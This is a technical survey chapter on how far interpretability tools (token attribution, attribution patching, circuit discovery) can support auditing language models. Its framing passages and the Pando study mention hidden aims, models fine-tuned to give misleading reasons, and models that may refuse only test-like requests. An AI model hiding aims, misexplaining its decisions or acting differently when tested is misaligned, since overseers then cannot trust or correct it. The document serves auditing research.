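An aim is hardest to detect with token scores when it never appears in the prompt, since there may be no relevant word to score. An auditor has a better chance if she examines the model's components, provided the aim leaves a recognisable trace in the activations or she can compare the model with a version from before it acquired the aim. But if the aim becomes active only on prompts she hasn't tried, activations from the prompts she has tried won't reveal it either.

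## How far token scores can be trusted

An auditor can use token scores to look for the words that triggered a refusal, but a method can score every word and still misrepresent what the model computed. The best-known evidence comes from image classifiers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer et al., 2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and recomputed the saliency map at each stage. A saliency map scores pixels as token attribution scores words. If the map stays the same, it can't be explaining anything the network learned.

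### Scores that survive random weights

Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative gradients during the backward pass. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight in the model was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a trained model. Plain gradients changed substantially, as they should.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers were randomized, but the signs of the scores changed so much that the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline stayed visible because both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so a black background pixel, which has the value 0, gets a score of 0 whatever the weights are.

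This matters less for text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the test on a BERT model that classifies film reviews. After randomisation, the integrated-gradients scores bore almost no resemblance to the originals, with a median cosine similarity near zero. A token's score is the sum over all the entries of its embedding, and the positive and negative terms partly cancel, so no outline of the input survives. The experiment used only ten examples.

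The randomisation test can expose a method that ignores the model, but it is a poor way to rank the others. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that pure noise passes it easily, since two noisy maps never look alike. They also show that randomising the upper layers leaves much of a network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, the upper layers can't respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after the upper layers are randomised. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did worse than gradient methods on the test, but clearly better when they blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured the effect on the prediction. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the task,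 and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the test.

A more useful check for an auditor is whether the scores change when the output changes. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) compares the token rankings that a method gives for different predictions of the same text classifier. The rank correlation was close to 1 for raw attention and rollout, which is expected because their scores don't depend on the output. It was also close to 1 for a partial form of LRP.

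### When two methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. An auditor who gets conflicting explanations may suspect that at least one of the methods is wrong.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that attribution methods often compute different quantities. Each method has to define what it means for a word to be absent, what to compare the prompt with, and how to divide the credit among words. Each of these choices can change the scores.

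Shapley values depend on how the calculation treats an absent cue. Suppose a model's output is $f = x_1$, so it reads only the first cue. In the data, the two cues are always both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the prompt contains both. If the calculation replaces an absent cue with a value drawn at random, ignoring the other cue, the scores are 0.5 and 0. If it instead infers the absent cue from the one that remains, the second cue reveals the first, and the scores are 0.25 and 0.25. The first pair of scores shows what the model reads, while the second shows what an observer can infer about the output from each cue. An auditor looking for a word to edit needs the first pair, because editing the second cue would not change the output.

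This reply removes the contradiction only for someone who knows which definition produced each score, so Sarpong and Commey want studies to report these choices. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Two equally good models may rely on different members of a correlated pair, in which case a faithful ranking must differ between them. This is a serious problem for general claims about what models of a certain kind rely on, but a smaller one for an audit of a single fixed model.

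### The impossibility theorem

Even a correctly computed score may not support the conclusion a user draws from it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a feature's score lets a user predict what happens when the feature changes. Its theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Plain gradients and deletion scores are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them.

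It also requires the baseline to include values outside the range of changes that the user cares about, as an all-zero baseline normally does. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with various straight-line behaviours further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Now take any two behaviours that the user wants to tell apart, such as a refusal score that rises with a cue and one that falls. For every rule that decides between them from the attribution scores alone,

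$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Specificity is the probability that the rule recognises the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability that it recognises the second. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. No rule can guarantee better results than tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for both.

A case with one cue shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Completeness then allows only one score, $f(1) - f(0)$, and the function may do anything in between. Each model below consists of two straight lines that meet at 0.5, with the second continuing past 1:

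| Model | $f(0)$ | $f(0.5)$ | $f(1)$ | Score | $f(1.2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | -0.4 |

A, B and C all score 1, but a slightly stronger cue raises A's output, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged. D scores 0, although it is as sensitive to the cue as B.

The theorem describes the worst case, and scores might be more reliable on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training networks on five sets of tabular data and three sets of images. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular way of estimating Shapley values, did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but no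 method did well on the images. None of the models processed text, so it remains unclear how badly language models are affected. The scores can still be correct despite the theorem. A score of 1 for model B is the difference in output between the cue being present and absent, but it shouldn't be read as a forecast for other values.

Asking the model directly avoids the problem. Suppose the auditor's question is only whether the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ when one feature moves by up to $\delta$. She can run the model on $n$ random values in that range and answer yes if any run shows such a change. This never flags a feature that has no effect. If the output changes at a rate of at most $L$, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the test can reach a sensitivity of

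$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

When the fraction is 0.1, 22 runs give a sensitivity of about 90%. The theorem limits only what a user can learn from the scores, whereas these runs test the model directly in the range that matters. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels would take roughly 20,000 runs. Replacing a suspect word in a prompt with synonyms and counting refusals is a similar test.

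### Deletion tests and the number of words kept

Researchers often compare attribution methods by deleting the tokens each method scores highest and measuring how much the model's output changes, as Ferrando and colleagues did with ALTI. But the output may change only because the edited prompt is unlike ordinary text.

Soft versions of the test try to reduce this problem by keeping each token with a probability equal to its score and setting the embeddings of the rest to zero. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that this favors methods that give most words fairly high scores, because they keep more of the text and their output stays closer to the original. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. When the test measured how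 well the kept words preserved the output, random scores came second out of eight with 0.132, while integrated gradients got 0.089.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average over the $m$ tokens equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one method scores two tokens 0.8 and 0.6, and another scores them 0.81 and 0.01. If each score is the probability of keeping that token, the first method keeps 1.4 tokens on average and the second keeps 0.82. To make both keep half the tokens on average, we can square the first pair, which gives 0.64 and 0.36, and take square roots of the second, which gives 0.9 and 0.1. The order of the tokens doesn't change. Huang and Chan repeat this for target fractions from 0.05 to 0.95. They measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change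 when it keeps the high-scoring tokens and, separately, when it loses them.

Huang and Chan compared eight methods and random scores on Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using five datasets. In tests that kept the high-scoring words, no method clearly won. All but one averaged within 0.02 of each other on each model, well above random scores. In tests that removed those words, their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, came first on both models. That result should be discounted somewhat, because on one model the lead came entirely from a single set of yes-or-no questions, and value zeroing had the highest average on the other four datasets. Huang and Chan also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines for each dataset and model, using the same measures they then reported.

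Ordinary deletion tests on the three classification datasets ranked the methods differently, with value zeroing first on Llama and raw attention first on Mistral. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama, integrated gradients and gradient times input did slightly worse than random scores in tests that removed the high-scoring words. Huang and Chan also note that the methods beat random scores only at targets above about one half, which gives an auditor who reads only the top five words little reason to trust them. Controlling the amount of text makes the comparison fairer, but inputs with zeroed embeddings are still not natural text.

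### Tests with a known answer

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, avoid deletion by building prompts where they know which text the answer came from. They ask a model a question without context, such as where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, then add a passage that contradicts its answer by saying the club is in Ankara. If the model then answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and a good explanation should highlight that passage. In a second setting, the passage is irrelevant but contains a tempting wrong answer. The other two settings use pairs of passages, either two that contradict the model's original answer in different ways or one contradictory and one irrelevant.

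The team compared four methods on five models with up to 7 billion parameters. Three were deletion, with a padding token in place of each word, integrated gradients, and the attention weights of one influential head in the last layer. The fourth, MechLight, adapts a technique from research on model components. If head $h$ adds the vector $r_h$ to the residual stream, its direct contribution to the logit difference between candidate answers $A$ and $B$ is

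$$S_h = r_h \cdot (W_A - W_B)$$

where $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the parts of the final matrix that produce the two logits. MechLight picks the head that most favours the answer the model gave, and uses that head's attention weights as the token scores.

MechLight did best overall. With two contradictory passages, its five highest scores removed about 25% of the uncertainty over which passage the model had used, compared with 18% for deletion. With one contradictory passage, deletion was slightly better at telling context from memory, by 20% to 17%, though deletion's results varied widely between models and datasets. Integrated gradients and last-layer attention removed about 9% of the uncertainty. Integrated gradients were much better at finding the answer word itself. Sun and colleagues measured this by averaging 1 divided by the word's rank, so first place counts as 1 and second as 0.5. With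 two passages, MechLight averaged 0.53, integrated gradients 0.44 and attention 0.16.

Part of MechLight's advantage may come from its contrastive target, since the other methods explained a single answer's logit. That target also requires the auditor to know both candidate answers in advance. In these prompts, she could tell which source the model had used by reading its answer. This is harder when the passage and the model's memory agree, and Sun and colleagues have no ground truth to test against in that case.

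All four methods got worse with longer passages. Deletion and integrated gradients tended to favour the later passage, while the two attention-based methods tended to favour the earlier one. The team also read 200 cases in which the model had copied its answer from the passage but none of the five top-scoring tokens was the answer. The scores often went to words like "the", to names near the answer or to the question itself. A user could not have found all of these problems with deletion tests. On capital-city questions with Qwen2.5-7B and a single passage, attention did best of the four when the researchers masked the top-scoring words, although it was the worst method overall at finding the answer.

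Zhang and colleagues, who ran the experiment with contradictory passwords, also hid a single password in irrelevant text and asked for it. Existing methods gave the irrelevant text more than half of the total score even in short prompts, and over 90% at 10,000 tokens. These shares may be less serious than they sound. If 50 relevant tokens score 0.2 each and 9,950 irrelevant ones score 0.01 each, the irrelevant text gets 91% of the total, but every relevant token still ranks above it. The misses among the top five tokens in Sun and colleagues' cases are more worrying, because users read those tokens.

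### Reading a high, low or zero score

A high deletion score means that removing the token lowered the logit of this output, though perhaps only because the edited text was odd. A high integrated gradients score means that the token accounts for much of the difference from the baseline. As model B shows, the auditor can't infer from it whether stronger wording would make a refusal more or less likely. Either score is a good reason for her to edit that word first, and then a low-scoring word for comparison.

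A low score justifies examining a word later, but not ruling it out. The word may have two strong effects that nearly cancel, as with "exploit" in the previous section, or it may be in a part of the prompt where the method tends to score words too low. If the prompt consists of separate documents, reversing their order can show whether the scores move with the text or stay with the position.

A score of zero is the easiest to misread. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying cancer trials who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. That doesn't follow, since model D also scores zero. A gradient may be zero just because of saturation, and a deletion score may be zero just because a second cue is enough by itself. An auditor should report that a word has no influence on a refusal only after replacing it with several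 alternatives, both alone and together with the other suspect words, and finding that the refusal rate stays the same.

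## How far circuits can be trusted

An auditor can test the effect of a single word by editing it, or of a single component by patching it, but a circuit is a claim about many components and connections at once. Researchers usually find circuits by quickly estimating the effects of patches instead of running them. They then average the estimates over many prompts and choose a cut-off for what to include. Each of these steps can change the resulting circuit.

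### Errors in attribution patching

Attribution patching extends a straight line from the current activation. Suppose the metric is $L = a^2$ and a patch moves $a$ from 1 to 3. The metric rises from 1 to 9, a change of 8. The slope at $a = 1$ is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, which is half the true effect. The estimate misses the other half because the slope gets steeper along the way. For a patch that changes an activation by $\delta$, a second-order term allows for this:

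$$m(a+\delta) - m(a) \approx \nabla_a m\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $m$ at $a$. In the example, the second derivative is 2, so the extra term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, and the total is 8, the correct value.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with real patches in GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They took the five components with the largest real effects and averaged the errors in their estimates, as a percentage of the range of real effects. The figures below show the lowest and highest error among the models tested on each task:

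| Task | Attribution patching | With the second-order term, in five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 15–22% | 3–18% |
| Completing a larger number | 7–44% | 7–23% |
| Recalling a fact | 42–69% | 32–64% |

The estimates were worst for factual recall, where the correction also helped least. On the number and fact tasks, the corrupted prompt was made by replacing one token with a random one, so errors may be smaller with a more careful edit.

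Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the patch. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the patched component's own function, and the two were almost unrelated. Correcting with the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%. This is a problem for earlier local corrections, such as recalculating the attention weights exactly.

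The full correction takes one extra backward pass for each head on each prompt. For the largest models, this took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task, compared with about 25 GPU-days for integrated gradients applied head by head. The correction can also make the estimate worse. If a patch moved $a$ from 1 to 3, and $L$ followed $a^2$ only up to $a = 2$ and then stayed at 4, the true change would be 3, the simple estimate 4 and the corrected one 8. Splitting the patch into two equal steps gives the right answer here, because the first step gives 2 + 1 = 3 and the second starts where the curve is flat and adds nothing. On the name task in Pythia-410M, the single-step correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps brought it down to 18% with five times the compute.

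Zhang and Wang also divide the second-order term by the original estimate to get a warning score. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large. Computing the score already requires the second-order term, so the score mainly helps an auditor decide where to use a five-step correction or a real patch.

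The uncorrected estimates may be good enough for a rough list of important heads. On GPT-2's name task, they recovered 19 of the 20 heads that real patching ranked highest. But they ranked one head 27th that real patching ranked 7th, and gave it less than a quarter of its true effect.

Nanda had suspected that the rescaling step, which he called "a particularly thorny nonlinearity", caused attribution patching's errors. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, fine-tuned GPT-2 until it worked almost as well with a fixed divisor in that step. Attribution patching was no more accurate in the modified model on 480 name-task prompts, so the error must come mostly from elsewhere. RelP also holds the divisor constant, so its better results on GPT-2 probably come more from its rule for MLPs. The modification did remove the error in a different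 measure, the direct contribution of each head to a logit. Researchers usually calculate this with the divisor frozen, which in the original GPT-2 small gave an average error of 49% of the true direct effect.

### Prompts, replacements and metrics

Real patches avoid these errors, but their results still vary from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on individual name-task prompts and found that the same connection's effect varied widely. A connection's average effect can therefore depend heavily on which prompts are sampled. Suppose one connection has an effect of 2 on half of all prompts and 0 on the rest, while another always has an effect of 0.9. The first should rank higher, with an average of 1. But in a sample where only 40% of prompts show its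 effect, its average is 0.8 and it ranks below the second.

They also ran edge attribution patching and its integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, on reworded prompts, and with different amounts of noise in the corrupted input. They used GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter Llama models. Nearly every kind of change produced markedly different circuits. They recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how much the circuit varies.

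Testing a finished circuit involves another choice. Researchers keep the circuit's connections and replace the signals on all the others, using values from another prompt (resampling), average values or zeros. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, examined whether this choice affects which circuit looks better. They started from published circuits for four tasks in small language models, and made variants of the same size by exchanging some parts for others. They gave each circuit a faithfulness score based on how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They also tested its behaviour on new prompts, usually by counting how often it gave the full model's answer. The figures show how often the score favoured the variant that behaved worse:

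| Task | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Completing a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Completing an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

The behavioural test used resampling, so the comparison somewhat favours resampling. Even so, a score is useless for choosing between circuits if it leads to the worse one more than half the time.

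Changing the metric helped little. Error rates were similar when Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison with logit differences and with probability differences. Even when all three metrics agree, they can rank two circuits wrongly. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between circuits that automatic methods had found for these four tasks, the worse circuit scored better on all three.

The circuit found also depends on the method used to find it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. For the same task, circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Changing the method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

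### When other components compensate

Removing a component can also change what the others do, as when GPT-2's backup heads took over from the name movers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) says that McGrath and colleagues described the same thing in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect. If a head adds 3 to the logit difference and a backup adds 2.8 when the head is gone, removing the head lowers the difference by only 0.2, even though its direct contribution is 3. Confusing the effect of removing a head with its direct contribution can mislead an auditor.

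Redundancy also makes the result of an automatic search depend on arbitrary details, such as the order in which it tests components. If routes A and B are each enough to produce a behaviour, a search that removes A first will find no change, discard A and then have to keep B. A search that starts with B will keep A instead. Either circuit reproduces the behaviour, but disabling it in the full model would not stop the behaviour, because the other route would still work.

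### Several explanations for one behaviour

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data can determine it uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to circuits in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. More than one algorithm can compute XOR. A network might check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it might check separately for "only the first is true" and "only the second is true" and accept either.

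The team ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for logic gates that could consistently describe its neurons, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' internal steps when the team intervened on them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different placements in total.

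The problem was worse in larger networks. As hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

XOR has only four inputs, so the data can rule out few explanations, whereas a language model offers far more chances to tell explanations apart. The team accepts that the problem may not carry over to such models, but thinks that anyone who expects it to disappear should show why. The team also discusses the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. This standard may satisfy an auditor as long as the rival explanations make the same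 predictions. But if one explanation is that a model refuses harmful requests and the other is that it refuses requests resembling a test, the auditor needs to know which is right.

### Consistency across prompts and specificity to a task

A useful circuit should contain mostly the same parts on different prompts for a task, and it should matter more for that task than for others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (May 2026) tests both properties in five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the name task, copying colours from the prompt, easy science questions, and hard science questions.

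For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of components. The *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* researchers defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared for at least half of the prompts. They repeated this with individual neurons, then set each circuit to zero and measured the loss of accuracy. With EAP-IG, the results were:

| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
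|---|---|---|
| Share of one prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit and not another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

RelP gave a similar pattern. Circuits of heads and MLP layers were therefore consistent but not specific, while circuits of neurons were the opposite. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Setting a whole MLP layer to zero removes everything the layer does, so some of the lack of specificity comes from removing such large units. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of learned features were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

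An auditor who found a set of heads and MLP layers that a model needs to refuse requests would also have to test the model on unrelated tasks with those parts removed, because the model might need them for almost everything.

### Different connections, same computation

In June 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different connections also work differently. In their main task, the model had to copy a sequence, such as by continuing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were in the training data. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they used four frequency bands and a mixed set, and ran the ACDC search three times on each, which gave 75 circuits in total.

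Circuits from different bands looked different. In the largest model, their overlap was 0.37, but repeated searches within one band reached only 0.39. The team then added the connections that appeared in just one band to those that all bands shared. The resulting gain in accuracy on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the added connections came from. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the fully shared connections lacked, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was unstable.

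In a more direct test that didn't use the circuits, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to use two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt signalled whether to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, switching off attention heads or MLPs confirmed that the rules relied on different parts. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

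In the largest Pythia model tested, circuits from the rarer words reached 92% accuracy on the more common ones, but circuits from the common words reached only 72% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. In a smaller experiment on verb agreement, connections from one word-frequency band also worked well on the others, but the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger.

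Researchers could easily miss such differences because many evaluations keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated the shared connections this way, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than with the selected connections alone.

### Scoring well without recovering the mechanism

In October 2026, Geng and colleagues tested four automatic methods on the four language-model tasks and on ten small artificial models whose mechanisms, unlike those of real language models, are known. They ran each method 30 times on each task and model. On the language-model tasks with resampling, the circuit that behaved worse had the better faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Most of these mistakes were small, with an average loss of 1 to 2 percentage points.

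In one model whose mechanism is known, that mechanism gave the full model's answer 97.8% of the time, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size did so 100% of the time. An auditor who judged circuits by behaviour alone would therefore choose an EAP-IG circuit over the true mechanism. Published circuits also vary in how well they reproduce their models' behaviour. The one for the name task matched GPT-2's answers 99% of the time, but the one for Python documentation matched its model's answers only 34% of the time.

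Geng and colleagues blame the misrankings partly on the replaced signals. Components inside a circuit still receive inputs from outside it, and replacing those inputs can create conditions that never occur in normal use. In 96 of 100 persistent misrankings, restoring some of the original signals made the score favour the better circuit. The team tried up to 50 sets of signals per case and confirmed the successful ones on new prompts. This shows that signals from outside the circuits can determine which one scores higher, but because the team tried so many sets, it is weaker evidence that the replaced signals caused each misranking. The same problem could affect MIB's rankings.

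### Where the studies disagree

The May and June studies interpret unstable circuits differently. The May study took the low recurrence of neurons as evidence that they describe a task poorly. Bayat Makou and colleagues, in the June study, would first ask whether the neurons found on one prompt could do the same work on another, which can't be determined by counting recurring neurons. Overlap is also a poor guide to whether two circuits perform the same task. Circuits for unrelated tasks overlapped by 0.56 in the May study, while circuits for a single copying task overlapped by as little as 0.37 in the June study. The first figure measures overlap in components and the second in connections, so they are only roughly comparable.

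The October results weaken part of the June argument. In the copying task, connections from a band helped that band more than the others by about 2 to 3 percentage points. This advantage vanished when the researchers used zeros as replacements, and they took it to be an artefact of resampling. But with zeros the larger models almost never copied correctly, so there was hardly any advantage left to measure, and Geng and colleagues found zeros especially unreliable. The lack of a significant advantage with average values is better evidence that it was an artefact. Geng and colleagues also accept that two circuits can give the same answers by different mechanisms. The case for a single copying mechanism therefore depends more on the two-rule control and the swaps between prompts than on the accuracy of the circuits.

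The dispute is partly about what counts as a different explanation. In the XOR study, Méloux and colleagues treated two explanations as incompatible even when both placed the same algorithm in different neurons. The 75 copying circuits are rival explanations by that standard, but partial views of one mechanism by the June standard.

### The defence of circuits

Defenders of circuit analysis can point out that researchers discovered all these problems by intervening on the model. Zhang and Wang could measure the error in attribution patching because they could run a real patch on any component and compare the results. If a head carries the repeated name's position, changing that signal should also have a predictable effect, and Wang and colleagues confirmed such a prediction in GPT-2.

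They can also reply that the mechanism may be stable even if the list of connections is not. The copying experiments support this for a simple task, and the components that recur across tasks may be general-purpose parts worth studying on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times, keeping the connections that most runs select, and testing each circuit under the conditions in which the others were found. These steps make a claim about a mechanism more credible, but only for the conditions tested.

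There is some evidence of this kind for refusal. When Cheng and colleagues traced steering vectors, a circuit found with one vector also worked for the others. For an ordinary refusal, an auditor could find circuits on several sets of harmful requests, test each circuit on the other sets, and actually patch the leading components. She should also disable the parts the circuits share and run the model on unrelated tasks, to see whether those parts are specific to refusal.

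## Which methods help an auditor predict or find hidden behaviour

An accurate explanation may still be useless to an auditor, for example if she could have learned the same thing by asking the model. To find out whether a method helps, researchers let auditors investigate model organisms with and without it, and compare the results. The auditors in recent tests are mostly AI agents, which can repeat an investigation many times without remembering the answer. In some tests they predict a model's decisions on new inputs, and in others they try to discover a behaviour that nobody has described to them.

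### Predicting decisions from ten examples

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, 720 times, each time on a newly drawn hidden rule. Each input describes a car, a film or a request to an AI system in ten named fields, such as price or fuel economy, and the model answers yes or no. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. Under one of the simplest rules, the model recommends any car from 2010 or earlier and rejects all others.

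A third of the models learned only to answer. Another third also learned to give the true reason, and the rest learned to give a confident reason based on fields that their rule ignores. Zhong and colleagues varied this because an auditor who can get the rule by asking doesn't need a white-box tool, and a test that overlooks this can give the tool too much credit. They also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy of the best possible predictor when it has the ten examples, the model's explanation and the new input, and let $A_1$ be its accuracy when it also has the tool's output. The gain is limited by

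$$A_1 - A_0 \le \sqrt{I/2}$$

$I$ measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond what the auditor could already work out. If $I$ is 0.02 nats (a unit of information), the tool can raise the best possible predictor's accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If an honest explanation already lets the auditor predict every decision, $I$ is zero and the tool adds nothing. But real auditors predict less well than the best possible predictor, so a tool can still help them by making information they already have easier to use.

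The auditor in the experiment was a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 saw ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool on those inputs, and wrote down the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then applied this rule to 90 other inputs. The first three columns show the percentage of decisions it predicted correctly, and the last shows how well GPT-5.1 named the right fields:

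| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | Honest explanation | Misleading explanation | Field score, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Features from sparse autoencoders | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
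| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to the outputs of its middle layers to show which tokens rank highest there. The field score is an F1 score out of 100, so an auditor who names two of a rule's three fields and nothing else gets 80.

Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about two points. RelP beat having no tool by 3.7 to 6.4 points, and gradients beat it by just under 3 points. Asking the model for a reason worked best when its explanations were honest, with RelP close behind. Asking was worse than having no tool when the explanations were misleading. To get a reason, the researchers made the model continue from "yes, because" or "no, because". Models that had never learned to explain themselves mostly added nothing or made something up, and their answers raised accuracy by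 only 1.4 points.

Zhong and colleagues used RelP, a circuit analysis method, to score prompt tokens rather than model components. They ran its modified backward pass all the way to the prompt and added up the token scores in each field. Both white-box methods that helped were therefore forms of input attribution.

Token scores helped much more with naming the fields than with predicting decisions. On four-field rules, RelP raised the field score from 34.0 to 56.7, but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. A four-field tree has 15 decision points, each with its own test, and ten examples are too few to determine them all. Token scores can show the auditor which fields matter, but not where the cut-offs lie or how the fields combine. The scores helped most when there were few examples. With three examples, RelP's lead in accuracy was about 10 points for models that gave no explanation or a misleading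 one, and it shrank as the number of examples grew.

### What each tool responds to

To explain these differences, Zhong and colleagues examined why a tool's score varied from field to field in the 80 car models without explanations. Some of the variation came from which field it was, some from the field's value, and some from whether the field was part of the model's rule, which is the only one of the three that helps an auditor.

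| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3% | 2% | 56% |
| Gradients | 5% | 2% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 0.2% | 2% |

Three ways of selecting autoencoder features gave even less useful scores than the logit lens. At most 2% of the variation in their scores depended on the rule. Many of the features, with labels such as "references to the BMW brand", were active when the text mentioned a BMW, whether or not the brand affected the decision. About 90% of the time, RelP scored a field higher in a model that used it than in one that ignored it. Gradients did so about 85% of the time, and the logit lens and the autoencoder features did no better than chance.

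For autoencoders, the team counted features whose labels mentioned a field, so it would have missed a feature that encoded the decision but had a different label. The team also left circuit tracing out of this analysis, so the results can't show why that method failed.

An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours and $600 trying to build a better auditor. It discarded versions that used autoencoder features, attention weights or hidden states. The best of its 78 versions combined RelP scores with the model's stated reasons and a list of simple candidate rules. Accuracy on the car models rose from 80.7% to 82.7%, a difference within the margin of error.

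### A test that suits token scores

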